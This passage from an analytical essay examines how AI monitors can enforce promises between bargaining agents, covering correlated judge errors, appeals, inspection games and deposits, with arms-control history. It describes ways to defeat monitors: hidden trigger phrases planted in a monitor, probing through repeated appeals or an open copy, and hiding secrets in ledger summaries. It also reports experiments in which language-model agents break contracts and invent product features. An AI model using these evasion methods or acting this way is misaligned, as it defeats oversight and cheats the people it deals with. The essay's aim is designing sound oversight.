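where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's panel had nine models from seven families, with a correlation of 0.391, so it was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. Their task was to say whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority was right 72 percent of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9 percent of cases. The correct answer was the majority opinion of 100 people, and people disagreed about many of the examples, so some of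 these errors may have been defensible readings.

Even highly accurate models tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as different versions of Gemini did. The errors of smaller open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models, but the smaller models were right only about two thirds of the time. A mixed panel of eleven did slightly worse than the three leading models on this test (91.5 against 93.3 percent) but did best on a second, harder set of answers.

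*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models to look for the reasons. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

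Panels therefore often fail to beat their best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise reports no clear gain from juries of three or four. A and B may still prefer a panel, because the best single monitor is no use to B if A has corrupted it.

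### Combining the verdicts of honest monitors

Suppose each monitor has a detection rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, and their errors are independent. If A and B require both monitors to flag a breach before acting on it, the detection rate is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the false alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If one flag is enough, a breach goes undetected only when both monitors miss it, so the detection rate is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, but the false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975.

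A would prefer the first rule and B the second. A majority of three detects more breaches than a single monitor and raises fewer false alarms. It detects a breach when all three monitors or exactly two flag it, so its detection rate is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. Its false alarm rate is 0.05³ + 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.00725.

Shared errors remove much of this benefit. Suppose the monitors' errors have the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured. We can model this simply by assuming that all the monitors return the same verdict in 56 percent of cases, as if they were one monitor, and err independently in the rest. For a majority of three, the false alarm rate is then 0.56 × 0.05 + 0.44 × 0.00725, or about 0.031.

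| Rule for finding a breach | Detection, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Detection, correlation 0.56 | False alarms, correlation 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Both of two | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 0.86 | 0.029 |
| Either of two | 0.99 | 0.0975 | 0.94 | 0.071 |
| Two of three | 0.972 | 0.00725 | 0.93 | 0.031 |

In 1,000 honest bargains, a majority of three would falsely accuse A about 31 times instead of 7. That is still better than the 50 false accusations from a single monitor, but perhaps not by enough to justify three times the computation. The correlation comes from a different task, so the true figures for A and B could be better or worse.

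Correlated monitors can also look more reliable than independent ones. Two independent monitors disagree in 9.5 percent of honest bargains, while two with a correlation of 0.56 disagree in only about 4 percent. A and B might take the lower figure as a good sign, but the correlated pair jointly accuses an honest A more than ten times as often.

### If a supplier cheats

These figures assume that no monitor is rigged. If both monitors must flag a breach and A's never does, the detection rate is 0.9 × 0 = 0. If one flag is enough and B's monitor always returns "breach", every bargain counts as breached.

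With a majority vote of three monitors, a single corrupted monitor can at most turn the majority rule into one of the rules for two honest monitors. If A's monitor always clears A, the other two must both flag a breach, so the detection rate is 0.81 and the false alarm rate is 0.0025. If B's monitor always accuses A, only one of the other two needs to flag a breach, so the rates are 0.99 and 0.0975.

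Suppose A and B each supply one monitor and a neutral firm supplies the third. If A's monitor always clears A and B's always accuses A, their votes cancel out and the neutral monitor decides every case. The rates are 0.9 and 0.05, the same as if A and B had used only the neutral monitor. This may well be the outcome, because each side has a reason to bias its own monitor whatever the other does. Each side would also have a reason to bribe the neutral firm, since its vote would decide every case.

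A monitor that always gives the same verdict would fail the acceptance test, so a careful supplier would use a hidden trigger instead. If A's monitor had a trigger and the other two were honest, the detection rate would still fall to 0.81, but the false alarm rate would stay at 0.00725, so the honest cases would not reveal the corruption.

### Five models from five auditors

A reader commenting on the 2026 blog post that proposed signed plans suggested a larger panel. Five auditing firms in five countries would each produce a model, and a gate would release only what a majority supported. The models would not be open-weight, so neither side could practise against its own copies. The reader was mainly concerned with leaks, but the arrangement would also affect how reliable the verdicts are.

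If five classifiers each have a detection rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, and their errors are independent, a majority vote has a detection rate of 0.991 and a false alarm rate of about 0.001. The vote still works with two corrupted members, but less accurately. If two always return "compliant", the other three must all flag a breach, so the detection rate falls to 0.9³ = 0.729. If two always return "breach", only one of the other three needs to flag a breach, so the false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.143.

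If the five models' errors have a correlation of 0.56, the detection rate is 0.94 and the false alarm rate 0.029, hardly better than for three. The main reason to add two more models would therefore be to protect against corruption. Five firms in five countries are harder to bribe than one, but their locations are weak evidence that their models make different mistakes. All five firms could have fine-tuned the same open-weight model on slightly different data. A trigger or weakness in that model might then affect all five, and A could use a single misleading phrase to win every vote.

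A and B could check for common ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes statistical tests that compare two models' weights to see whether the models were trained from separate random starting points. The tests identified all the related pairs among 21 open-weight models, even when one of a pair had been trained much further. Someone would have to run them on the five secret models, perhaps in a trusted execution environment. But the tests don't detect shared training data, so two models trained separately on the same transcripts would pass as independent.

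To make their classifiers' errors independent, the firms would have to build on different model families, collect and label their own examples, and avoid training on one another's verdicts. Different instructions might also help, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that combining model families under the same prompt did not make their errors independent. But A and B agreed on one wording of the question so that every monitor would apply the same standard. Letting each firm write its own prompt could bring back disagreements about what "relied on" means.

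A more direct test would be to measure how often the monitors are wrong together. Suppose A and B test three monitors on 500 honest bargains, each with a false alarm rate of 0.05. If the errors are independent, two or more monitors should falsely accuse A in about 4 of the bargains. If the errors have a correlation of 0.56, that should happen in about 16, a large enough difference to notice. Like the acceptance test, this would probably miss a phrase that A was holding back to fool all three.

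## Settling a disputed verdict

Suppose the monitor reports a breach over A's offer of 9 June, and A insists that its agent worked out 43 euros from public prices. Or suppose A and B use two monitors and get different verdicts. Either way, somebody has to review the case. A and B should agree before the first bargain who will review it, what evidence they may see and who holds A's deposit in the meantime, because once a verdict is in dispute, each side will favour whatever rule helps it win.

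### Appealing to the monitor

The 2026 prototype for signed plans comes with a proposed appeals process, which would run in the same trusted execution environment as the first verdict:

1. After a flag, the flagged party has a fixed time to respond.
2. It can add context that the monitor lacked, or propose a new question whose answer would clear it. The new question has to be of a kind the other side will accept.
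3. The environment judges the response under prompts that both sides have signed.
4. The environment records the outcome in a public ledger, a list that it can extend but nobody can edit.

A can therefore show the monitor a confidential file without showing it to B, and B can't use the appeal to ask about A's budget. For the offer of 9 June, A could submit the page from the price index and C's quote. Or it could propose the question "Did the agent's notes contain the price of 43 before it opened B's disclosure?"

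The prototype's designers argue that a monitor can be stricter if there is a good way to correct its false alarms. In the invented test of A and B's plan, lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 raised the detection rate from 90 to 96 percent and the false alarm rate from 5 to 14 percent. If appeals then cleared nine in ten of the flagged honest buyers and one in ten of the flagged cheats, the final detection rate would be about 86 percent and the final false alarm rate 1.4 percent. Far fewer honest buyers would lose their deposits than at the higher threshold without appeals, but a few more breaches would be missed. If appeals cleared only half of the flagged honest buyers, 7 percent of honest buyers would still lose their deposits, and A and B would have done better with the higher threshold and no appeals. Nobody appears to have measured how often such appeals succeed.

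The process also helps only when the monitor wrongly reports a breach. If it wrongly returns "compliant", B has no evidence for an appeal, because it never sees the records.

### Whether an honest party can always clear itself

The proposal assumes that the flagged party has evidence to clear itself if the flag was wrong and has none if it was right. This is a strong assumption, because a false alarm implies that some fact would correct it, but not that A has a record of that fact. If a manager settled on 43 euros over the phone, the evidence is in the manager's memory, and a note written after the accusation is weak evidence.

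Because A's agent is software, A could sometimes create the missing evidence. The environment could run the agent 100 times on the inputs it had on 9 June and 100 times on the same inputs without B's disclosure. If the average offers were 43.1 and 43.0 euros, B's figures probably made no difference, but they probably did if the average without them was 48. The environment would need hashes of the agent and its inputs recorded at the time of the offer, since otherwise A could substitute an agent that always bargains hard. The test would also be unreliable if the agent had copied B's figures into its notes in March and only the disclosure was removed.

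Even this test wouldn't settle the June case if A and B agreed on every fact but disagreed about what "relied on" means, and more evidence from A's files wouldn't help. UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook on verifying arms control treaties, warns that some breaches come from genuine misunderstandings about a treaty's terms.

Sometimes the evidence exists but A can't show it. Suppose 43 euros came from a quote by another supplier, D, to whom A had promised confidentiality. The sealed environment would keep the quote from B, but D might still object to its prices being used in B's dispute at all. If A then declines to appeal, it looks guilty. In arms control, according to UNIDIR and VERTIC, refusing a compulsory inspection can count as a violation in itself and as an implicit admission of guilt. By contrast, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed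 a state to refuse a challenge inspection within two hours if it gave reasonable assurances that the site held no weapons covered by the treaty. A might offer a similar assurance through a statement from D's auditor that the quote existed and was dated before 9 June.

The monitor may also repeat its mistake. If it always gives the same verdict on the same records, rerunning it on those records won't correct the error. An appeal to a different model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. If the first model wrongly flagged 50 honest buyers, a second model with independent errors and a false alarm rate of 5 percent would leave two or three accused. If its errors had the correlation of 0.56 found among leading models, it would leave about 29. If B had planted its phrase about flange depth, the phrase would still be in the records on appeal. A needs to be able to ask for a rerun with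 B's messages reworded, or for a judge that B didn't supply.

The other half of the claim, that a guilty party has nothing to offer, is also doubtful. The daily hashes stop A from inventing a note after the accusation, but a careful cheat would have written "aluminium fell, so 43" before sending the offer.

### What the ledger catches

A guilty party can also keep appealing until one appeal succeeds. If each appeal had an independent 10 percent chance, at least one of ten would succeed about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The ledger is supposed to expose this by listing every appeal, accepted or rejected, and briefly noting what changed in each successful one, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." Many rejections would suggest that a party was probing the monitor, since an honest party would need only an occasional correction, which would work the first time.

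But if the monitor is an open model, A can test its appeals on its own copy and file only the one that works, which will look like an honest correction. The ledger is therefore most useful when A can't copy the monitor or can't predict which model will review the appeal.

The ledger can also leak information. A model in the environment writes the summaries, and five words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 1,000 can carry about 50 bits, enough for A's reserve price and several other secrets. A and B could replace the summary with one of eight agreed codes, such as "missing file supplied", which carries at most 3 bits. They could also limit A to two appeals. Without any summary, B could then see only six possible histories for a bargain, from an immediate "compliant" to two rejected appeals. That is about 2.6 bits instead of one bit.

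If the ledger were public, C would also learn that somebody had accused A of misusing a supplier's figures, so A and B might prefer to share the entries only with each other and whoever hears later disputes.

### Giving the case to someone else

One 2026 suggestion for the Glass Perimeter is to have a neutral party's computer in the sealed room judge how serious an apparent violation is. Another is to send in a team of people to examine the data. A and B could also name an arbitrator when they sign the plan.

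| Who decides | Speed | Secrecy | Who could corrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral machine in the sealed room | Minutes | Records stay in the room, and both sides can limit the output | Whoever builds, programs or maintains it, or a party that has found its weaknesses |
| Human inspectors | Days | Inspectors remember what they read, including secrets unrelated to the case | Either side, through bribes, threats or the prospect of a job |
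| Arbitrator chosen in advance | Weeks | One person reads the records, but the losing side may demand to see the evidence | The side that can offer more future work |

The machine is the only one of these that could handle many cases. A busy data centre would have about 28 disagreements a day about honest cases, and if each took an inspector two hours, they would occupy seven inspectors full-time. However, the machine's supplier would be as tempting to bribe as the supplier of a neutral third monitor, and the machine may misinterpret cases in the same way as one of the monitors.

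Human inspectors can notice things nobody told them to look for. An inspector might ask, for example, why the manager phoned the agent's operator two minutes before the offer. UNIDIR and VERTIC count this as an advantage over technical devices, but note that inspectors vary in skill and may learn sensitive things unrelated to the treaty. Pay could also be a problem, because an inspector might not want to offend a likely future employer that pays far more. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the salaries of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at 80,000 to 130,000 dollars a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn 500,000 to 3 million.

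An arbitrator is slow, but can decide what "relied on" means and order A to pay half the deposit if the answer wasn't clear beforehand. A and B have to choose the arbitrator before a dispute arises. Most treaties that mention the International Court of Justice let a dispute go there only if both states consent, and a state that expects to lose has a strong reason to refuse. A and B could agree on ten arbitrators in advance and use jointly generated random numbers to pick one for each case, so that neither would know whom to bribe until late in the process.

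These methods can also work in sequence. The neutral machine could review every split verdict first and pass on only the cases where the two sides agree on the facts but disagree about what the promise means.

### How the INF Treaty handled disputes

Arms control has mostly left the parties to settle disputes themselves. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Article XIII set up a Special Verification Commission, which would meet at either side's request to resolve compliance questions and agree on ways to make the treaty work better (quoted in Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute*, 2016). The commission had no neutral member. According to a history of the inspections hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the two senior representatives took turns presiding,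 and the talks were confidential, though the documents recording their results normally weren't.

Much of the commission's work concerned equipment. It was still negotiating in the summer and autumn of 1988, when inspectors carried out more than 200 inspections under provisional rules. In December 1989 it finished the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which lists many of the permitted instruments by maker and model number. The two sides had to agree even to add flashlights and compasses.

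The memorandum also covered disagreements at the airport. If the host's escort thought an item could do something unrelated to the treaty, the leader of the inspection team could explain what it was for. If the escort remained unconvinced, the item stayed behind, and the escort and team leader each sent their written views to their governments. Some rules made disputes less likely. When the two sides weighed a missile from a hoist, the host could attach its own load cell in line with the inspectors', so that both instruments measured the same weight at the same time.

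Within months, these arrangements were tested by CargoScan, a large American x-ray machine at the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk, in the Urals. The factory was still allowed to make the long-range SS-25, which looked much like the banned SS-20 from outside. The x-ray could tell them apart, but it could also reveal details of the SS-25's design. The memorandum therefore limited the image to part of the second stage, and inspectors had to erase any image that showed more.

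In February 1990 the Americans declared CargoScan ready. Soviet officials objected to its tape storage, operating procedures and x-ray safety, according to the history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that the Soviets mainly wanted to make sure CargoScan would not photograph more of the missile than necessary. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and the Soviets refused to have it scanned. The two sides moved it into a building at the gate, where it stayed under American observation for eight days.

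On 9 March the Soviets took the railcar away unscanned, and later two more. The American commander declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights, and he had the first missile's canister opened. Justin Lifflander, an inspector who looked inside, describes this in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015). The missile had three stages, like the SS-25, rather than two, like the SS-20. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days they agreed on technical and operating changes, and by the end of the month the machine was scanning missiles. Lifflander recalls that the Americans classed the episode as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

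The same commission failed to resolve a later dispute about compliance. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, the 9M729, and in 2016 it called the commission's first meeting in thirteen years. Both sides raised their concerns but made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. A meeting in 2017 achieved little more. VERTIC's *Design Matters* (2018) partly blames the treaty's design, because the right to inspect had ended in 2001 while the ban continued. Russia maintained that the missile complied but would not let Americans examine it, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile at Heart of Nuclear* (2018). The United States left the treaty in 2019.

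At Votkinsk, both sides could stand in front of the machine and change how it worked, and the Americans could also check by opening a canister. In the later dispute, one side was accusing the other of cheating and had no right to see the evidence. A joint committee of A's and B's engineers might therefore be able to settle complaints about the monitor, such as a file format it misreads, but would probably deadlock over whether A had broken its promise.

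Two-party treaties rarely use neutral inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that states inspect each other in 95 percent of the bilateral cases, while multilateral treaties use an institution's inspectors 47 percent of the time. They argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Their analysis came out of a two-day research event, and it is only indirect evidence about settling disputes because the figures cover who inspected, not how disputes ended. A and B couldn't afford an institution of their own, but a trade association could run one for thousands of similar contracts.

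Andersson Sundén and colleagues also report that states don't formally request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator, and suggest that anomalies in computer use should trigger inspections automatically. B might be as reluctant to accuse A if A were its largest customer. B would never have to accuse A if every disagreement between the monitors went to the neutral machine automatically.

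### While the dispute is running

A dispute takes time, and somebody bears the cost of waiting. Each possible default gives one side a reason to drag things out:

| Default until the decision | Who gains from delay | How that side could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| A blocked message stays blocked | B | Provoke a flag, then prolong the dispute until C's offer expires |
| A blocked message goes out once A appeals | A | Use B's figures, appeal every block and argue later |
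| B receives the deposit at once | B | Provoke a flag, then hold up the appeal while it has the money |
| A keeps the deposit until the end | A | Appeal every verdict, right or wrong |

A neutral account largely solves the problem for a reporting monitor. A pays the deposit into it before B discloses its costs, and neither side can touch the money until the dispute is over. A then gains little by stalling if the loser also pays interest and the cost of the appeal. The plan also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if there is no decision by then. If the rule always gives the money to the same side, that side will stall. It would be better to let the first verdict stand only if A caused the delay, and to return the deposit to A if B did.

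A blocking monitor is harder to deal with, because sending the message may do irreversible harm, but if it is held back, A may lose the deal. Lifflander writes that the Soviets at Votkinsk put the cost of the delay at 27,000 dollars and asked, only half-jokingly, whether the Americans would help pay it.

The memorandum had a rule for a similar situation, in which the x-ray machine broke down while a railcar was waiting. The inspectors had four hours to repair it, and if they failed, the railcar could leave without a scan. But if the host or an event beyond anyone's control had caused the fault, the railcar had to stay until the machine worked again. This kept the inspectors from holding up the factory by neglecting their machine, and the host from getting a missile out unscanned by sabotaging it. The rule covered breakdowns, so it didn't help in March 1990, when the two sides disagreed about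 whether the machine was approved.

A and B could adopt something similar. A flagged message would wait for perhaps four hours while the neutral machine reviewed it. If there was no decision by then, the message would go out, unless A had caused the delay by withholding a file. A could still stall in ways that are hard to trace, such as supplying a file so large that the machine needs five hours to read it. A and B would also need a rule for disputes about the monitor itself. They could fall back on a cruder check that both had already accepted. For example, a filter for B's exact figures would miss most subtle breaches, but it would let A keep bargaining while the engineers argued.

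## How reliable the monitor must be for the promise to hold

A's deposit has to be large enough that A would rather keep its promise, but small enough that A is still willing to sign. Whether any amount meets both conditions depends on the monitor's detection rate and false alarm rate.

### How large the deposit has to be

Let G be A's gain from a breach, L the deposit it forfeits if the monitor reports one, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate. If A breaks its promise, it gains G and loses dL on average. If it keeps its promise, it still loses aL on average, because the monitor sometimes accuses it falsely. Keeping the promise is at least as good for A when −aL ≥ G − dL, or

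(d − a)L ≥ G.

With G = 10, d = 0.9 and a = 0.05, L must be at least 10/0.85, or about 11.8. If A would gain 30 by using B's figures against C, its deposit must be about 35.3. A worse monitor requires a larger deposit. If the monitor caught 40 percent of breaches and falsely accused A in 30 percent of honest bargains, L would have to be 300 for the same gain of 30. If the two rates were equal, no deposit would work, because A would lose it equally often whether it cheated or not.

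A will sign only if its benefit from the deal, V, exceeds its expected loss from false penalties, aL. In the example, V is 50, so A signs with the better monitor, where aL is about 1.8, but refuses with the worse one, where aL is 90.

At the smallest deposit that deters A, an honest A loses an average of aG/(d − a) per bargain. This equals G/(d/a − 1), so the loss depends on the monitor only through the ratio of d to a. With G = 30 and V = 50, any ratio above 1.6 keeps the loss below V. Even a monitor that caught half of all breaches and falsely accused A in 30 percent of honest cases would meet this condition. But A would then have to deposit 150, three times what the deal is worth to it, and may not have the money.

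B also has to guess G, because it doesn't know how much A buys from C. If A might gain as much as 100, the deposit should be about 118. An honest A would lose about 5.9 per bargain, so B can reasonably ask for this safety margin.

A hidden trigger is a bigger problem. If A has one that always works, d is zero for its breaches and no deposit deters A. If averaging the monitor with another model stops the trigger half the time, d is 0.45 and the deposit would have to be 75. But B would see a detection rate of 0.9 in the acceptance test and might accept a deposit of 35.3. A would then gain 30 from a breach and lose about 16 on average.

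### What a report of a breach means

The more often A keeps its promise, the less reliable each flag is, so a deposit that works will make most of the monitor's flags false. If A breaks its promise in 20 of 1,000 bargains, the monitor flags 18 of those breaches and 49 honest bargains, so about 27 percent of its flags are correct. If the deposit deters A completely, every flag is false.

A still has to forfeit the deposit when this happens. If B returned it whenever A was probably innocent, A would have little to fear from breaching. An automatic penalty therefore makes sense, but only if it does limited harm when applied wrongly. A can tolerate losing 35 occasionally. Telling A's other suppliers that it cheats would do too much harm, because the evidence is wrong almost three times out of four. An appeal could return some of the wrongly forfeited deposits, and A and B could offset the rest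 by lowering the price of the order by 1.8.

### What a series of clean checks shows

B may also want to know how often A breaks its promise overall. Suppose a share p of A's bargains contain a breach, and B checks n of them at random with a monitor that makes no mistakes. The chance that B finds no breach is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if B finds no breach in n checks, it can be 95 percent confident that p is below about 3/n. For 300 checks, this limit is 1 percent, however many bargains A made in total. A busy data centre could do 300 checks in a day, but if A and B bargain once a week, they would need almost six years.

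If the monitor detects only a fraction d of breaches, a random check finds one with probability pd, so the upper bound on p becomes about 3/(nd). With 300 clean checks, B can only conclude that p is below 1.1 percent if d is 0.9, or below 2 percent if d is 0.5. Here d must be the detection rate for the breaches A actually commits. If A adds a trigger to its notes whenever it cheats, d is zero for those breaches and the checks put no limit on p, since all 300 could come back clean even if A had cheated every time.

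False alarms cause a different problem, because even honest bargains would produce flags. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, 300 honest bargains would produce about 15 flags, and the chance of none is about 1 in 5 million. B would therefore have to judge whether there were more flags than honest bargains would produce. With exactly 15 flags, B could be 95 percent confident that p was below roughly 3 percent, but only if it knew the false alarm rate exactly. The test on 500 honest bargains left a range of 3 to 7 percent, or 9 to 21 false flags in 300 bargains. B would learn more if the neutral machine or an inspector reviewed each flag, as long as these reviews cleared nearly all the false ones.

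### Why inspectors check at random

Checks cost money, so B may prefer not to check every bargain. Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s and lists later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring. It treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing in which the party under test can choose its behaviour to avoid detection.

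*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes a simple version. Suppose a check costs B 2 and always finds a breach, and finding one is worth 40 to B. A gains 30 from a breach and loses 60 if B finds it. If B checked every bargain, A would never cheat, so B could save money by not checking. But if B stopped checking, A would cheat. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so both randomise. In the paper's equilibrium, A breaches at a rate equal to B's cost divided by B's reward, or 2/40 = 5 percent. B checks at a rate equal to A's gain divided by the penalty, or 30/60 = 50 percent.

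Doubling the penalty to 120 would therefore not make A cheat less. B would check only a quarter of bargains, and A would still cheat in 5 percent of all bargains. If the monitor makes mistakes, B has to check more often. At a penalty of 60 and the usual error rates, B would have to check 30/(0.85 × 60), or about 59 percent of bargains.

B does better if it can announce its policy and commit to it, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. Suppose B commits to checking 51 percent of bargains with the perfect monitor. On average, A then loses slightly more from cheating than it gains, so it always complies. The checks cost B about 1 per bargain. Without the commitment, the average gain from B's checks would cover their cost, but B would lose 5 percent of 70, or 3.5 per bargain, to A's breaches.

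B's commitment to check has to be binding, because once A complies, B would prefer to skip the checks. A and B could write the checking rate into their signed plan and have the program choose which bargains to check. The program would use random numbers that A and B generate together after A has sent the hashes of its records. A would then know the rate but not which bargains would be checked.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studied an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods. Suppose it has one inspection for four periods, and being caught costs the other side as much as a successful violation would bring. The inspector should use the inspection in the first period with probability 1/5. If it doesn't, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second period, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the fourth. These probabilities don't depend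 on how many violations the inspector has already missed, which is useful because it usually doesn't know. If the inspector commits to this schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as an inspection remains. After that, nothing deters it. A and B can avoid this problem by drawing separately for each bargain, so that A always faces some chance of a check.

### Bargaining over the threshold

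An honest A prefers a high threshold to reduce false accusations, but a dishonest A also prefers one, to get away with more cheating. B therefore can't tell from A's preference alone whether A plans to cheat.

The deposit that A is willing to pay tells B more. The following table shows the deposit each threshold requires, using the invented test results from A and B's plan and a gain from cheating of 30:

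| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Smallest deposit that deters A | Average loss to an honest A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 36.6 | 5.1 |
| 80 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
| 95 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 43.5 | 0.4 |

All three combinations deter A. If A can afford the larger deposit, it should choose a threshold of 95, which costs it the least when it is honest. B should be suspicious if A insists on 95 but refuses to deposit more than 40. Cheating would then raise A's expected penalty by only 0.69 × 40 = 27.6, less than the 30 it would gain.

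If B receives forfeited deposits, it collects 5.1 per honest bargain at a threshold of 60 but only 0.4 at 95, so it has a reason to argue for a strict monitor even when A would comply anyway. If A and B send the money to a charity instead, B loses that incentive, but it also gets no compensation for real breaches, and every false alarm is a loss to the two sides together.

*Inspector Leadership* (2009) questions models that treat inspection as a pure conflict, because both players have an interest in avoiding false alarms. B does here, since it loses 50 per bargain if A tires of false accusations and buys elsewhere. If B has also promised to keep A's order forecasts confidential, applying a strict threshold to both promises would expose B to false accusations too.

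### Blocking, deposits and ending the relationship

Whether A and B can tolerate false alarms also depends on what happens after the monitor flags a message. If the monitor only blocks messages, a false alarm does little harm as long as A can reword the message in time. But A also loses nothing when the monitor blocks a real breach, so A can keep rewording it until a version gets through. Blocking therefore needs a limit on attempts, or a penalty for too many.

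A deposit tolerates false alarms better, because A and B can choose its size and return it after a successful appeal. If B receives the forfeited deposit, the two sides together also don't lose the money.

Ending the relationship is the harshest of these penalties, and it punishes B too. Suppose each bargain is worth 50 to each side, and there is a 90 percent chance that both will still be in business for the next one. Without false alarms, the relationship is worth 50/(1 − 0.9) = 500 to each. If they end it at the first flag and the false alarm rate is 5 percent, it is worth 50/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 345, even if A never cheats. That is almost a third less, and the threat deters A far more than necessary.

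They would do much better to skip one bargain after each flag and then resume. The relationship would be worth about 478 to each side. A would lose about 43 from each flag, so cheating would raise its expected loss by 0.85 × 43, or about 37, which is still more than the 30 it would gain. This suits agents that can't post a deposit but expect to deal with each other often. It wouldn't deter A from cheating in a bargain it knew was their last.

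### Experiments with AI agents

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether language models keep agreements, with and without enforcement. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026), agents played the customer and supplier in a catering business. To study how the agents carried out contracts, the experimenters gave them 180 prepared ones, each lasting 11 weeks, with payments and deliveries in alternating weeks. Nobody enforced the contracts, and the experimenters told each agent to maximise its own payoff.

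The agents were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. They played against a program that kept its side of the contract as long as they kept theirs, and they broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and role. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90 percent of its games as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment once it had received all the goods. Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't help. Telling the agents not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced breaches to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. B can't rely on such instructions, because A writes them and would earn more without them.

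Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared ways to support cooperation in four games where each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. They tested six models in every combination and scaled the payoffs so that 0 meant everyone acted selfishly and 1 meant everyone cooperated:

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Seeing a new partner's past actions | 0.32 |
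| Playing repeatedly with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Letting a mediator act for players who choose to use it | 0.70 |
| Agreeing on payments that depend on each player's actions | 0.80 |

Payments did better than repeated play, which is some support for using a deposit instead of threatening to end the relationship. But when Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to the models that earned the most, repeated play, mediation and payments all reached about 1. The games also revealed every relevant action accurately, so in the terms used above, d was 1 and a was 0.

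In an experiment in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), a language model judged compliance. Two agents had to cross a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each move, and they could promise to pay for each other's moves. When these promises weren't binding, agents broke an average of 32 percent of them, and the rates for the six models ranged from 1 to 94 percent.

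The agents could also negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, code listed the squares that each player would pay for and transferred the chips automatically. A player who couldn't pay got a score of zero. In the other, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and a judge model read the negotiation before each move to decide whether the contract covered that move. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 61 percent of games without a contract, 79 percent with the code and 46 percent with the judge.

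Wyse and colleagues report that the judge was highly accurate and attribute the poor result to the agents' behavior under the ordinary-language contract. The agents proposed about half as many further trades as they did under the code, apparently because they thought the contract already gave them what they needed. Most of the models ran only once on each board, and all were older than those in the catering experiment. Still, the result suggests that A and B should use code for any part of the promise that code can check, and make sure their agents know what the rest covers.

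*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to A and B's situation, because the enforcer had only unreliable evidence. Language models acted as merchants and wrote product listings in a simulated market. Under competitive pressure, they invented product features in 63 to 80 percent of cases even when told to be honest. The platform couldn't check the listings and saw only complaints, including some that satisfied buyers made by mistake. It responded to complaints by lowering the merchant's rating, which reduced sales.

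When every complaint carried the same penalty, honest merchants kept 91 percent of their normal sales. Yang and colleagues then penalized merchants only for complaints above a threshold, set slightly higher than the usual rate of mistaken complaints. They made this penalty heavier for highly rated merchants, because buyers question their claims less. With these changes, honest merchants kept all their normal sales.

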